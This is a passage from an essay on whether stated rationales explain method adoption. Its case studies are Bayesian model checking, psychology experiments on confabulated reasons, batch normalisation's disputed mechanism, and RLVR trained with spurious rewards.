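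Robert and Casella attribute the long delay to weak computers, unfamiliar mathematics and doubts about whether the method was practical. Tanner and Wong (2011), in *From EM to Data Augmentation*, think the deeper reason was that statistical problems have a different structure from those in physics, so statisticians first had to learn which extra variables to add. They published a method of this kind in 1987, which may incline them to that explanation. All four specialise in computation and could be expected to emphasise it, but the timing supports them. The coherence argument was just as good in 1960 as in 1995, so it can't by itself explain why Bayesian methods spread so quickly in the 1990s.

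Psychology shows the same delay. Savage co-wrote a paper for psychologists in 1963. *A Systematic Review of Bayesian Articles in Psychology*, by van de Schoot, Winter and colleagues, covers 1,579 articles from 1990 to 2015. Among those using regression and related models, none applied Bayesian methods to a substantive psychological question before 2000. The first two, from 2000, used the methods to get round computational problems in complex models. Later users had other reasons too, such as wanting to include prior information. Some may also have noticed that in 78 simulation studies comparing Bayesian methods with others, about 70 percent of the abstracts reported that the Bayesian method did better.

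The philosophy may still have motivated the small group who built the tools. Smith led the earlier work on approximating the sums and also co-wrote *Bayesian Theory* (1994), a leading statement of the standard view. At a meeting in 1992, the statistician Peter Clifford joked that you used to be able to recognise a Bayesian by "his obsession with coherence". If people like Smith kept working on the calculations because they believed the philosophy, then the philosophy helped cause the later adoptions, even though it was not why later users adopted the methods.

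### Gelman and Shalizi's argument

Gelman and Shalizi call the standard view "the usual story". Their argument against it is roughly this:

1. By updating, an analyst can only move probability around among the models she has already included. A model that starts with a probability of zero stays there.
2. In social science, every model in use is false, and analysts know it.
3. With more data, the posterior generally concentrates on whichever of these false models fit best. They may or may not be good enough for the purpose, and the posterior doesn't show which.
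4. Analysts therefore have to compare the fitted model with the data directly.
5. In doing so they can reject a model before they have a better one, which is not a step in updating.

Suppose an analyst assumes that a coin's tosses are independent, when they actually alternate between heads and tails. After 100 tosses, she concludes that the chance of heads is 50 percent, give or take about 5 points. After 10,000 tosses, the margin is half a point. She is now much surer of her estimate, but she still can't predict the next toss, even though it is always the opposite of the last one.

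A *posterior predictive check* would expose the mistake. The analyst draws values from the posterior, uses them to simulate new data sets of the same size, and compares these with the real one. She can look at graphs or choose some feature T of the data and calculate

Pr(T(simulated data) > T(real data) | real data)

For the coin, T could be the number of switches between heads and tails. Most simulated sequences of 100 tosses would have between 40 and 60, but the real one has 99. A very small probability suggests that the model is wrong in this respect. A large one shows only that this feature of the data is unsurprising under the model, which is weak support for it if a false model would probably have passed too.

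An analyst can add more models and compare their posterior probabilities, but nobody can list every model that might be right, and a catch-all hypothesis of "none of the above" doesn't specify how probable the data are. The comparison can also depend on details that hardly matter otherwise. Suppose an analyst gives an unknown quantity a flat prior from −10 to 10, and the data place it near 2, give or take 1. Widening the prior to run from −1,000 to 1,000 would barely change her estimate, but it would make the odds on her model against a rival 100 times lower.

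Gelman and Shalizi also deny that a prior has to express anyone's beliefs. Statisticians who think that all their models are false can't sincerely give them a total probability of 1. Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as one more assumption, useful because it makes estimates less sensitive to noise, and test it along with the rest of the model. People can axiomatise many ways of learning, so to prefer Savage's axioms we would need to know that they lead to good results, and coherence doesn't guarantee that.

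### Income and voting

Their main example comes from Gelman's research on how income affects voting in American states. He and his colleagues began with the model

Pr(votes Republican) = logit⁻¹(aₛ + bx)

where logit⁻¹(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Income x runs from −2 for the poorest of five groups to 2 for the richest. The number aₛ measures how Republican state s is, and b measures how much more Republican richer voters are. Each state has its own aₛ, but all the states share one b.

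They plotted the survey averages for each income group in each state against the fitted curves, and the two did not match. So they gave each state its own slope, bₛ. The new model showed that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

Updating the first model would not have been enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose two states are evenly divided between the parties, and the true slope is 0.5 in the poor state and 0.1 in the rich one. Republican support then rises with income from 27 to 73 percent in the poor state, but only from 45 to 55 percent in the rich one. An analyst whose model has a single slope for both states might estimate it as 0.3, which gives 35 to 65 percent in each. More surveys would make her more certain of 0.3, but she would still be wrong about both states.

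Gelman and his colleagues never calculated the probability that either model was true, but they needed Bayesian inference to fit so many slopes at once, because the surveys included few people from small states. After the 2008 election even the second model failed, especially when they tried to separate ethnic groups, so they expanded it again to allow for curved patterns.

Updating might well have favoured the second model if they had included both from the start, but somebody first had to think of letting the slopes vary, and by their account the graphs prompted the idea. They had already described this sequence of models in 2008, so they didn't invent it for the philosophical paper.

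### Whether the standard philosophy did harm

Gelman and Shalizi claim that the standard philosophy has at best encouraged researchers to skip model checks, and at worst led theorists to discourage them. More than once, they had met Bayesians who saw no point in checking a model because it was subjective by definition. They also quote a 1995 textbook's claim that tests without a rival model "have no role to play in the Bayesian framework".

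This is good evidence that the philosophy discouraged some people from checking their models, but it doesn't show how many, or that they would have checked otherwise. Non-Bayesian statisticians have no such philosophy, yet Mayo (2013), in *The error-statistical philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, complains that they also test their models' assumptions less often than they should. Both groups probably skip checks partly because checking takes time and may undermine a result.

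### Replies from Bayesians and from Mayo

The journal published the paper in 2013 with five commentaries. In one of them, *The humble Bayesian*, Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013) agree that analysts must check their models but want to keep Bayesian confirmation as the central method of inference.

Other defenders of the standard view treat checking as a rough substitute for updating over a larger set of models. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, suggests that when an analyst notices a pattern in a graph, her brain may be doing something like Bayesian inference. He also thinks she should finish a check by fitting an expanded model. He fitted a straight line to 50 data points he had simulated from a slight curve. A check for curvature gave a probability of 11.6 percent, too high to reject the line. When he added a curvature term to the model, it clearly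 detected the curve, estimating the term at 0.23 with a 95 percent interval from 0.20 to 0.26.

This shows that a badly chosen check can miss an obvious problem. Kruschke's check used only four of the 50 points, and an analyst who wants a particular answer can keep trying different checks. But Kruschke knew to add a curve because he had looked at a graph, which is what Gelman and Shalizi recommend. His method is a better account of how to confirm a suspicion than of where suspicions come from.

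Mayo agrees with Gelman and Shalizi that checking isn't Bayesian, but denies that it is purely deductive. A bad fit shows that something in the model is wrong, but not that the slopes should vary, because the fault could lie in another assumption, such as the independence of the observations. On her account, data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a *severe test*, one that would probably have revealed an error if there were one. She would list all the assumptions and test them in order, because a failure of one can distort the test for another. In an earlier blog exchange about Bayesian practice, Mayo (2012) had asked, "doesn't what is actually doing the work deserve its own epistemological grounding?"

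Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, conceded much of this. They had no general answer to when a discrepancy is large enough to matter or what to do about it, and said their applied work had the same gap. Mayo's account does better here because it ranks checks by how likely they are to catch an error. But she herself complains that tests are neglected, so her account describes how analysts ought to work more than how most of them do.

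### The debate since 2024

The standard view still has defenders. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025), for example, argues that scientists falsify a model when its posterior probability becomes negligible compared with an alternative's. This fits cases in which the alternative already exists, but it fits less well with a study of redistricting that Gelman and Gary King published in 1994. They had assumed that redrawing electoral districts changes one party's advantage by a constant amount. A graph showed that this was wrong before they had another model to compare. The main effect of redistricting turned out to be a reduction in bias towards either party.

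Sumpter sides with Gelman and Shalizi. He argues that Bayes' rule only relates probabilities that the analyst fixed when she set up the model, so real learning happens when she replaces the model. In his example, a fan's daughter finds in her father's records that 9.55 percent of shots straight after a goal go in, compared with 10.05 percent after a miss. She discovered this effect without a model that included it, though she could now build one.

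Model checking has become part of the standard advice. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) makes it the last step of an analysis, Bayesian or not, and *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) recommends *Bayesian Workflow*, a new book by Gelman and collaborators on how to build, check and improve models. Practice may be changing more slowly than the advice. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) observes that many ecologists don't make full use of model-checking tools.

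### Whether the new philosophy is also a later rationale

Gelman and Shalizi's philosophy of Bayesian statistics largely came after the practice it describes. *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) traces predictive checks to papers from 1967, 1980 and 1984. In their rejoinder, Gelman and Shalizi said they wanted their framework to "catch up" with statistical practice, and that its links to classical philosophers such as Karl Popper were not crucial.

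The simpler idea behind it is older. In 1996 Gelman, Meng and Stern wrote that a Bayesian analysis can be very misleading if the model is far from plausible, so any meaningful analysis should include a check. They gave this reason while developing the checks, and it was very probably a working reason. Gelman later summed up his practice as "Trust, but check" in *Rejoinder* (2008).

The new philosophy also explains the details of the method better. Someone who believed that the posterior contained everything relevant would have no reason to simulate data sets and compare them with the real one. The new philosophy also gives more reason to choose one model over another. The coherence argument applies equally to the first voting model and the last, but the last did better on the checks. If Gelman's group had stopped thinking of priors as beliefs, their estimates would have been the same, but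 without the graphs they might have kept the single slope. This is a thought experiment, since nobody repeated the study without the checks.

It does worse at explaining why *Bayesian* methods succeed. In their reply to a commentary by Stephen Senn, Gelman and Shalizi conceded that they could have got similar results with other statistical methods. They thought a method mainly needed to combine different kinds of data, become more flexible as data accumulated and avoid overfitting, and they regarded the special advantages of Bayesian inference as secondary. They also claimed no novelty for their techniques, so we can't yet credit the philosophy with a new success.

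Their account of what they do is testimony, like Watt's and Diesel's, though they gave it while still using the method. In their reply to Mayo, they admitted that they had relied on introspection and feared they had not done it carefully enough.

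## Psychological experiments on how people explain their choices

Gelman and Shalizi had good reason to distrust their own introspection. Psychologists have tested how well people can identify what influenced their choices. An experimenter varies one thing at random, and if people's choices change with it, she knows that it affected the choices and can compare it with the reasons people give. Historians of methods almost never have this kind of independent knowledge of the true cause.

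### Influences that people don't report

The best-known result, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), was found by accident. Nisbett and Wilson had tried without success to influence shoppers' judgements of clothes by changing how the clothes smelled. In one study they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when interviewers asked about it directly. In a second study, 378 people who judged four different nightgowns also tended to favour those on the right.

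In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name things, such as a detergent. Some pairs hinted at an answer, as "ocean–moon" did at Tide. Memorising the relevant pair doubled the average frequency of the hinted answer, from 10 to 20 percent. Students gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide" and almost never mentioned the word pairs, though they could remember them. But about half of those who gave the hinted answer would have given it anyway, so for some of them the mother's detergent may have been the whole reason. The experiment shows that the group's explanations left something out, but not which students' explanations were wrong.

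Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment that is closer to invention. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. Maier's subjects were explaining an idea they had just had, whereas Hill was recalling a decision more than thirty years old.

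Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, summarises Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion that people usually infer the causes of their behaviour from general ideas about why people do things, even when they get the cause right. An inventor's account of what prompted an idea may therefore depend heavily on what seems likely to have prompted it.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. They also predicted the results badly, since most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect and many they expected not to matter did. A historian who rejects an inventor's testimony because another motive seems more plausible may be guessing in much the same way.

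### Whether the shoppers could have known

Each shopper could see the position of the stockings but made only one choice from one arrangement, and the influence of position appeared only when the experimenters compared many shoppers. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, argues that failing to report a cause is different from having no access to it, and that people who don't know how an experimenter will analyse their choices can be perfectly rational and still not mention what she varied. He also thinks it may be reasonable to give an implausible answer when a psychologist asks an impossible question, such as which of several identical pairs is best.

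This helps explain why nobody volunteered position as a reason. It explains less well why shoppers denied that position mattered, since those who didn't know could have said so. The dispute continues. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have misidentified what people in the stocking study were supposed to introspect.

### Defending a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false explanations of their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

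People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Even when Johansson and colleagues included everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed, the figure was no more than 26 percent. People detected somewhat more switches when they had unlimited time, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that later interviews indicated participants had not simply been afraid to say that something odd was going on. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

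Some participants justified their choice by a feature that only the switched face had. One person who had chosen a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the woman they had originally chosen, such as her smile, although the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Many answers were too general to assign to either face.

Raters who didn't know which trials were which scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of switched ones. A confident, detailed explanation was about equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so a historian should not trust an inventor's account more merely because it is vivid. Johansson and colleagues mention the more radical possibility that explanations of real choices are usually made up as well. Their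 experiment can't establish that, because people might explain a real choice from memory and invent a similar explanation only when they are shown the wrong photograph.

### Fitting a principle to a verdict

Shoppers and people looking at photographs gave particular reasons, but the rationale for a method is a general argument. The experiments closest to that case are two studies of professional philosophers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked philosophers and two comparison groups to judge moral dilemmas, then asked whether they accepted general principles that would explain such judgements.

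In the best-known dilemma, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the "Switch" case, someone can divert it to a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the "Push" case, someone can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. People who see Push first tend to condemn pushing and then rate Switch about as badly. People who see Switch first tend to approve of it but still condemn pushing. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the percentages who rated the two cases the same:

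| | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics (91 people) | 50% | 75% |

The *doctrine of double effect* holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of achieving it. It is the standard explanation of why diverting the boxcar (Switch) might be acceptable and pushing the man (Push) might not. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), 62 percent of philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, favored the same response, the gap grew to 70 percent against 28 percent. Schwitzgebel concludes that skill in philosophy may lie more in choosing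 principles to defend verdicts already reached than in applying principles consistently.

A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog objected that looking for the principle behind one's judgements is the proper way to do ethics. Goodman thought people justify rules in general partly this way. Schwitzgebel replied that such a principle may even be true, but he worried that the judgements behind it depended on the order in which the cases were presented, and no philosopher would accept that order as a reason.

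A larger study did not replicate the effect on principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Order again affected judgements of the cases. Participants gave Push and Switch the same rating 24 percent of the time when Switch came first and 45 percent when it came second, and philosophers were about as susceptible to this effect as the others. But 59 percent of philosophers accepted double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62 percent after seeing it second. This small difference is in the opposite direction to the original gap of 16 points, and its confidence interval excludes that gap.

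The new study differed from the old one in several ways, such as leaving out the moral luck cases. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, which is too few to rule out the earlier effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that principles may be sensitive to such details of context, but they thought of this after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

They did find a change in one principle. Some participants saw a version in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor, so nobody touches him. Of the philosophers who saw this version, 32 percent later said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22 percent of those who saw Push. This suggests that cases can influence the principles philosophers accept, but it is weaker evidence of rationalisation than an effect of order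 would be, because a different case may add something worth considering, whereas reordering the same cases should not.

### Familiarity and replication

The philosopher Regina Rini thought it strange that the order of cases should affect experts. If someone asked Peter Singer about a problem he has written about for forty years, he would presumably remember his answer and not work it out again. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study was partly a response to an early version of her criticism. Philosophers who said they already knew the cases, had stable opinions about them or were experts on them showed order effects no smaller than those of other philosophers. Rini replied that "stable" is ambiguous and that professionals may not like to call their opinions unstable.

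Schwitzgebel (2015) also replied to Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, who pointed out that people may learn something from the first case and that even perception shows order effects. He thought philosophers were unlikely to have learned anything relevant from cases they knew well. He agreed that one experiment would not change anyone's views for long, but said the worry is that opinions may shift from one occasion to the next. He also granted that two studies are far from decisive.

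Effects of wording have held up better than the effect on principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about disasters in which the choice was between a programme that would save a fixed number of people and a gamble on saving everyone. 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the question described the outcomes as deaths, but only 32 percent did when it described the same outcomes as lives saved. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) reported preregistered tests of five effects of this general kind. Together, the five effects influenced moral philosophers, and not significantly less than laypeople. Only the deaths-or-lives effect was individually significant for philosophers, and a bias that earlier researchers had reported in both groups was probably absent.

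### When rationalising may be useful

Cushman, the psychologist who worked on both studies of philosophers, later defended rationalisation. He defines it as working out what beliefs and desires would have made an action rational after performing it, and then often adopting them. His argument is roughly this:

1. Instincts, social norms and habits influence what people do without any reasoning from beliefs and desires.
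2. Evolution, culture and experience have shaped these influences, so the resulting actions tend to be useful.
3. Beliefs and desires that would make a useful action rational are likely to be true or useful themselves.
4. People who adopt them can then reason about situations that the instinct, norm or habit doesn't cover.

In Fiji, for example, custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of the forbidden kinds are toxic, but women generally avoid them because of the custom, without knowing exactly what the danger is. A woman who explains her behaviour by supposing that the food is dangerous is mistaken about why she avoids it but mostly right about the food. She may then also keep it away from sick people. Cushman calls this kind of explanation a "useful fiction".

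If he is right, a rationale that had nothing to do with a method's adoption can still contain knowledge gained from using the method, provided people kept the method because it worked. In the experiments with stockings and photographs, the choices came from a shelf position or a card trick, so people had no such knowledge to extract when they explained them.

Even a useful practice can fit several explanations. Cushman says that people should choose between them partly by what they already believe. For example, someone who recoils from a snake should conclude that snakes bite, not that they shoot crossbows. Trotter's belief that acid cured scurvy was plausible given what people knew in 1800, but it still led him to recommend the wrong crystals. The Fijian custom also covers some harmless seafood, so a woman who reasoned this way would wrongly believe that seafood to be toxic.

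Stafford objects that the effects Cushman wants to explain are small. In one study Cushman cites, experimenters tricked people into thinking they had chosen between holiday destinations. People's ratings of the destinations changed by about 0.07 on a six-point scale from before the trick to after it. In a classic experiment from 1959, ratings of how much people enjoyed a task differed by 1.40 on an 11-point scale between groups of only 20 people each. Small changes in a rating could still change a close decision, but they are poor evidence that people routinely invent their convictions.

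Altay and Mercier (2020) object that the data don't show that rationalising improves decisions. They think people rationalise to protect their reputations, and that rationalisations affect people's behaviour because others hold them to account. This is close to what Skinner argued about insincere principles. Cushman accepts that concern for reputation probably explains part of the phenomenon. Thomas and Sarnecka add that rationalising can help people by making their beliefs less accurate, which would break the link between a useful belief and a true one. That link is the important part of Cushman's argument for someone deciding whether to rely on a method.

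### Hypotheses written after the results

Scientists can also fit a hypothesis to a result and publish it as if they had proposed it before seeing the result. The social psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice in *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A scientist who openly fits a hypothesis to known results isn't HARKing, because they aren't misrepresenting the order of events. Kerr's survey data suggested that at least some forms of HARKing were common, and that researchers widely considered the practice inappropriate.

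*When Does HARKing Hurt?* (Rubin, 2017) covers cases in which researchers remove a hypothesis without saying so because the results went against it. Readers then can't see the failed hypothesis or tell that its replacement came later. A paper's introduction is therefore poor evidence of why researchers ran a study or tried a technique. Heisenberg's rule about observable quantities was in print before his theory, but few published rationales can be dated independently in this way.

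It is less clear how much this harms the science. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputes the twelve potential harms that Kerr listed, and *HARKing: From Misdiagnosis to Misprescription* sets out when the practice makes findings more reliable and when it makes them less reliable. Neither position makes a misleading introduction more useful to a historian.

### From individuals to institutions

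The philosophers in the 2015 study decided much faster than an institution, which may argue about a method for years. In the ordinary version of the study, they typically spent 49 seconds on the first boxcar case and 34 on the second. Those told to reflect took about twice as long and were just as sensitive to the order of the cases, but an extra minute is still far less than the months the Medical Research Council spent planning its streptomycin trial. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer one identical pair of stockings to another, so position could easily decide their choice. A committee choosing between treatments usually has better reasons to prefer one.

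In a preliminary, informal check of published papers on the boxcar problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman saw no strong relationship between the order in which philosophers presented the cases and the conclusions they reached. They may have first encountered the cases in a different order, but the check does not support the idea that order effects decide what philosophers publish.

In the experiments with stockings and photographs, people gave their reasons only after choosing, so those reasons could not have influenced the choice. Members of an institution, however, often have to persuade one another before they act. An argument made before a vote can influence the vote, even if the speaker thought of the argument to defend a preference he already had. The experiments therefore cast more doubt on memoirs and interviews than on letters and minutes written while a decision was still open.

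Groups can also influence people in ways they don't report. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people who overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure were less likely to help when more bystanders were present. The researchers asked about this influence "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", and people persistently denied it. Others who heard the experiments described also predicted that bystanders would make no difference. Members of a committee could all give the same sincere reasons for a choice and still leave out their effect on one another.

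## Controlled experiments on AI training methods

People who train neural networks can study a method much as the psychologists studied choices, by training one network with the method and another with part of the method changed. A laboratory can repeat a training run as often as its computing time allows, whereas nobody can rerun the planning of the streptomycin trial without Fisher.

A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It is arranged in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. During training, a computer feeds the network a small batch of examples and measures how wrong its answers are (the *loss*). It then calculates the *gradient*, which is how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning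 rate sets the size of these adjustments. The computer repeats the process with another batch, often millions of times.

In an ablation, researchers can keep a training method but remove only the effect that is supposed to explain its success. If the network still benefits, the benefit came from something else, at least in that network.

### Batch normalisation

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced an operation that soon became standard in image recognition. For each unit in a layer, the operation takes the unit's values across a batch of examples, subtracts their average, and divides by their standard deviation. If the values for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in the earlier layers turned the original values into 25, 45, 65 and 85, the normalised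 values would be the same. The network then multiplies the normalised values by a learned number γ and adds another, β, so it can restore the original scale if that helps.

Every training step changes a network's earlier layers, so the average and spread of the later layers' inputs keep changing. Ioffe and Szegedy called this *internal covariate shift* and argued that it slows training because each layer has to keep adapting to these changes. On this account, batch normalisation should help by keeping the average and spread steady.

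Batch normalisation let an image classifier called Inception learn in fewer training steps. The original network needed 31 million steps to label 72.2 percent of a set of test photographs correctly. With batch normalisation alone, it needed 13.3 million. With several further changes, including a learning rate five times as high, it needed 2.1 million, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 14 times fewer steps. The original network could not use that learning rate because its weights grew until the computer could no longer represent them.

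There was much less evidence for the rationale. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network to read handwritten digits and plotted the inputs to one typical unit. With batch normalisation, the inputs were steadier and the network was more accurate, but batch normalisation could have caused both without the steadier inputs improving the accuracy.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation helps training by making each layer's inputs more stable. They trained an image classifier without batch normalisation, with it, and with it followed by random noise. The noise changed the average and spread of every unit's values differently at each training step, so the later layers received less stable inputs than in the network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary normalised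 one, and much better than the one without normalisation.

When Santurkar and colleagues added the same noise to the network without normalisation, the network failed to train. Unstable inputs can evidently do harm, and batch normalisation somehow lets a network tolerate them. This differs from the original rationale, which was that the method works by removing the instability.

Santurkar and colleagues also tested a definition of shift closer to what happens in training, since Ioffe and Szegedy had never specified how to measure it and a defender could say that the noise was the wrong kind. They calculated the gradient for one layer before and after updating all the layers below it. If the updates below disrupt the layer's learning, the two gradients should differ. They differed about as much with batch normalisation as without it, and sometimes more. In a simplified 25-layer network, the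 two gradients were almost the same without batch normalisation and almost unrelated with it, yet the normalised network still did better.

### The replacement explanation

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss *smoother*, meaning that the slope changes less abruptly as the weights change. A network with a single weight x and the loss ½cx² shows why this would help. The slope at x is cx, so a step with learning rate η takes x to

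x − ηcx = (1 − ηc)x

The best value of x is zero. If c is 4 and the learning rate is 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.6 and training succeeds. If the learning rate is 0.6 instead, each step multiplies x by −1.4, so x jumps back and forth across zero and gets further away. Training works only if the learning rate is less than 2/c. In a smoother loss, where c is 2, a learning rate of 0.6 multiplies x by −0.2 each step and works well.

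They supported this with measurements and with a proof about a single layer. Let G² be the squared length of the gradient with respect to one unit's outputs for a batch of m examples, and σ the standard deviation of those outputs. With batch normalisation, the squared length is at most

(γ²/σ²) × (G² − S²/m − R²/m)

S is the sum of the gradient's entries, and R is the sum after multiplying each entry by the matching normalised output. Suppose the outputs are 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the gradient's entries are 3, −1, 1 and 1. Then G² is 12, S²/m is 4 and R²/m is 0.8. If γ equals σ, the squared length falls from 12 to at most 7.2. The two subtracted terms correspond to shifting all the outputs by the same amount and to stretching them about their average. Normalisation cancels both changes, so neither affects the loss.

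This explanation led to a result that the old one could not have predicted. Santurkar and colleagues tried other ways of rescaling the outputs that left the inputs to later layers even less stable than in an ordinary network. These methods also made the loss smoother, and they improved training about as much as batch normalisation did. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) added some support through a different kind of test, a search for two-dimensional slices of the loss that match random black-and-white patterns. Such slices were much harder to find in networks with batch normalisation.

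But the proof applies to one layer at one moment, and a network that starts in a smooth region may not stay there. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) examines training that uses every example at each step. The measure of smoothness that Santurkar and colleagues had used stayed near zero at first, then jumped to 2/η, the limit in the one-weight example, and remained there. This happened with and without batch normalisation. The paper concludes that there is no evidence that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother along the training path. Ordinary training uses small batches, so this doesn't settle the matter, and batch normalisation could still help a network survive a higher learning rate at the start. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (2025) directly challenges a smaller claim from 2018, that the method also gives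 training a better starting point.

Textbooks differ in the explanation they give. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives both explanations and prefers smoothing because it can be tested more directly. That is an advantage, although smoothing has done badly in one of the tests. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still present internal covariate shift as the problem that batch normalisation solves, eight years after the noise experiment.

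The choice of explanation matters to people who redesign the method. Many recent networks use an operation that takes less computation and rescales the values without subtracting their average. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), subtracting the average also stops weights from drifting steadily downwards in networks whose units give mostly positive outputs. An engineer who thinks the subtraction only corrects covariate shift would not expect removing it to bring back the drift.

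### Alchemy and engineering

Doubts about batch normalisation had become public in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi accepted an award at the field's main conference for work with Ben Recht. Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists made useful discoveries in metallurgy and glassmaking, but they also believed they could turn lead into gold. He cited batch normalisation as one example of a technique that everyone used and nobody could explain. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that engineering often precedes theory, as the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He added that researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than a decade because the theory was missing.

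LeCun and Rahimi were largely answering different questions. LeCun was addressing whether to use a method, and his point holds for anaesthesia too. Rahimi was asking for simple experiments to reveal the mechanism, and these can be run without a general theory. The noise experiment came five months later, and Santurkar and colleagues thanked Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft.

In 2018, Lipton and Steinhardt made the narrower complaint that papers often present speculation as explanation. Their first example was internal covariate shift. The 2015 paper seems to state technical facts about it, but the term is too vague for anyone to tell whether the claims are true, and later writers repeated them as well known. The paper also used "covariate shift" much more loosely than statisticians, who had used it for cases where the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same.

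Lipton and Steinhardt accepted speculation in papers if it was kept separate from other claims. They praised the paper that introduced dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training, because it confines its long speculation about a parallel with sexual reproduction to a section headed "Motivation". Such a section also helps historians, because it records what the inventors had in mind without making their claims about the mechanism look better supported than they were.

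### Rewards for correct answers

Developers have trained many recent language models to solve mathematical problems by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks each one against the known solution, and training makes the correct answers more probable. Unlike training from human preferences, RLVR doesn't need people to judge the answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the term to the training recipe for the model Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to another model, DeepSeek-R1.

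In the most common version, called GRPO, the computer scores each answer relative to the others for the same question:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If only the first two of four answers are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the first two answers more likely and the other two less likely. The obvious rationale is that correct rewards teach the model to reason by showing it which attempts succeed.

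Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by replacing the rewards used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the model scored 49.4 percent before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
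| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. On problems from a 2024 competition, random and wrong rewards each raised accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 competition, whose questions were newer than the model, correct rewards did clearly better, and the others changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

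The result also depended heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards generally did little for Meta's Llama models or the openly documented OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues partly attributed the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python code in its answers. Before training, the model wrote code in 65 percent of its answers, although it couldn't run it. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for those without. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually rose to 95.6 percent.

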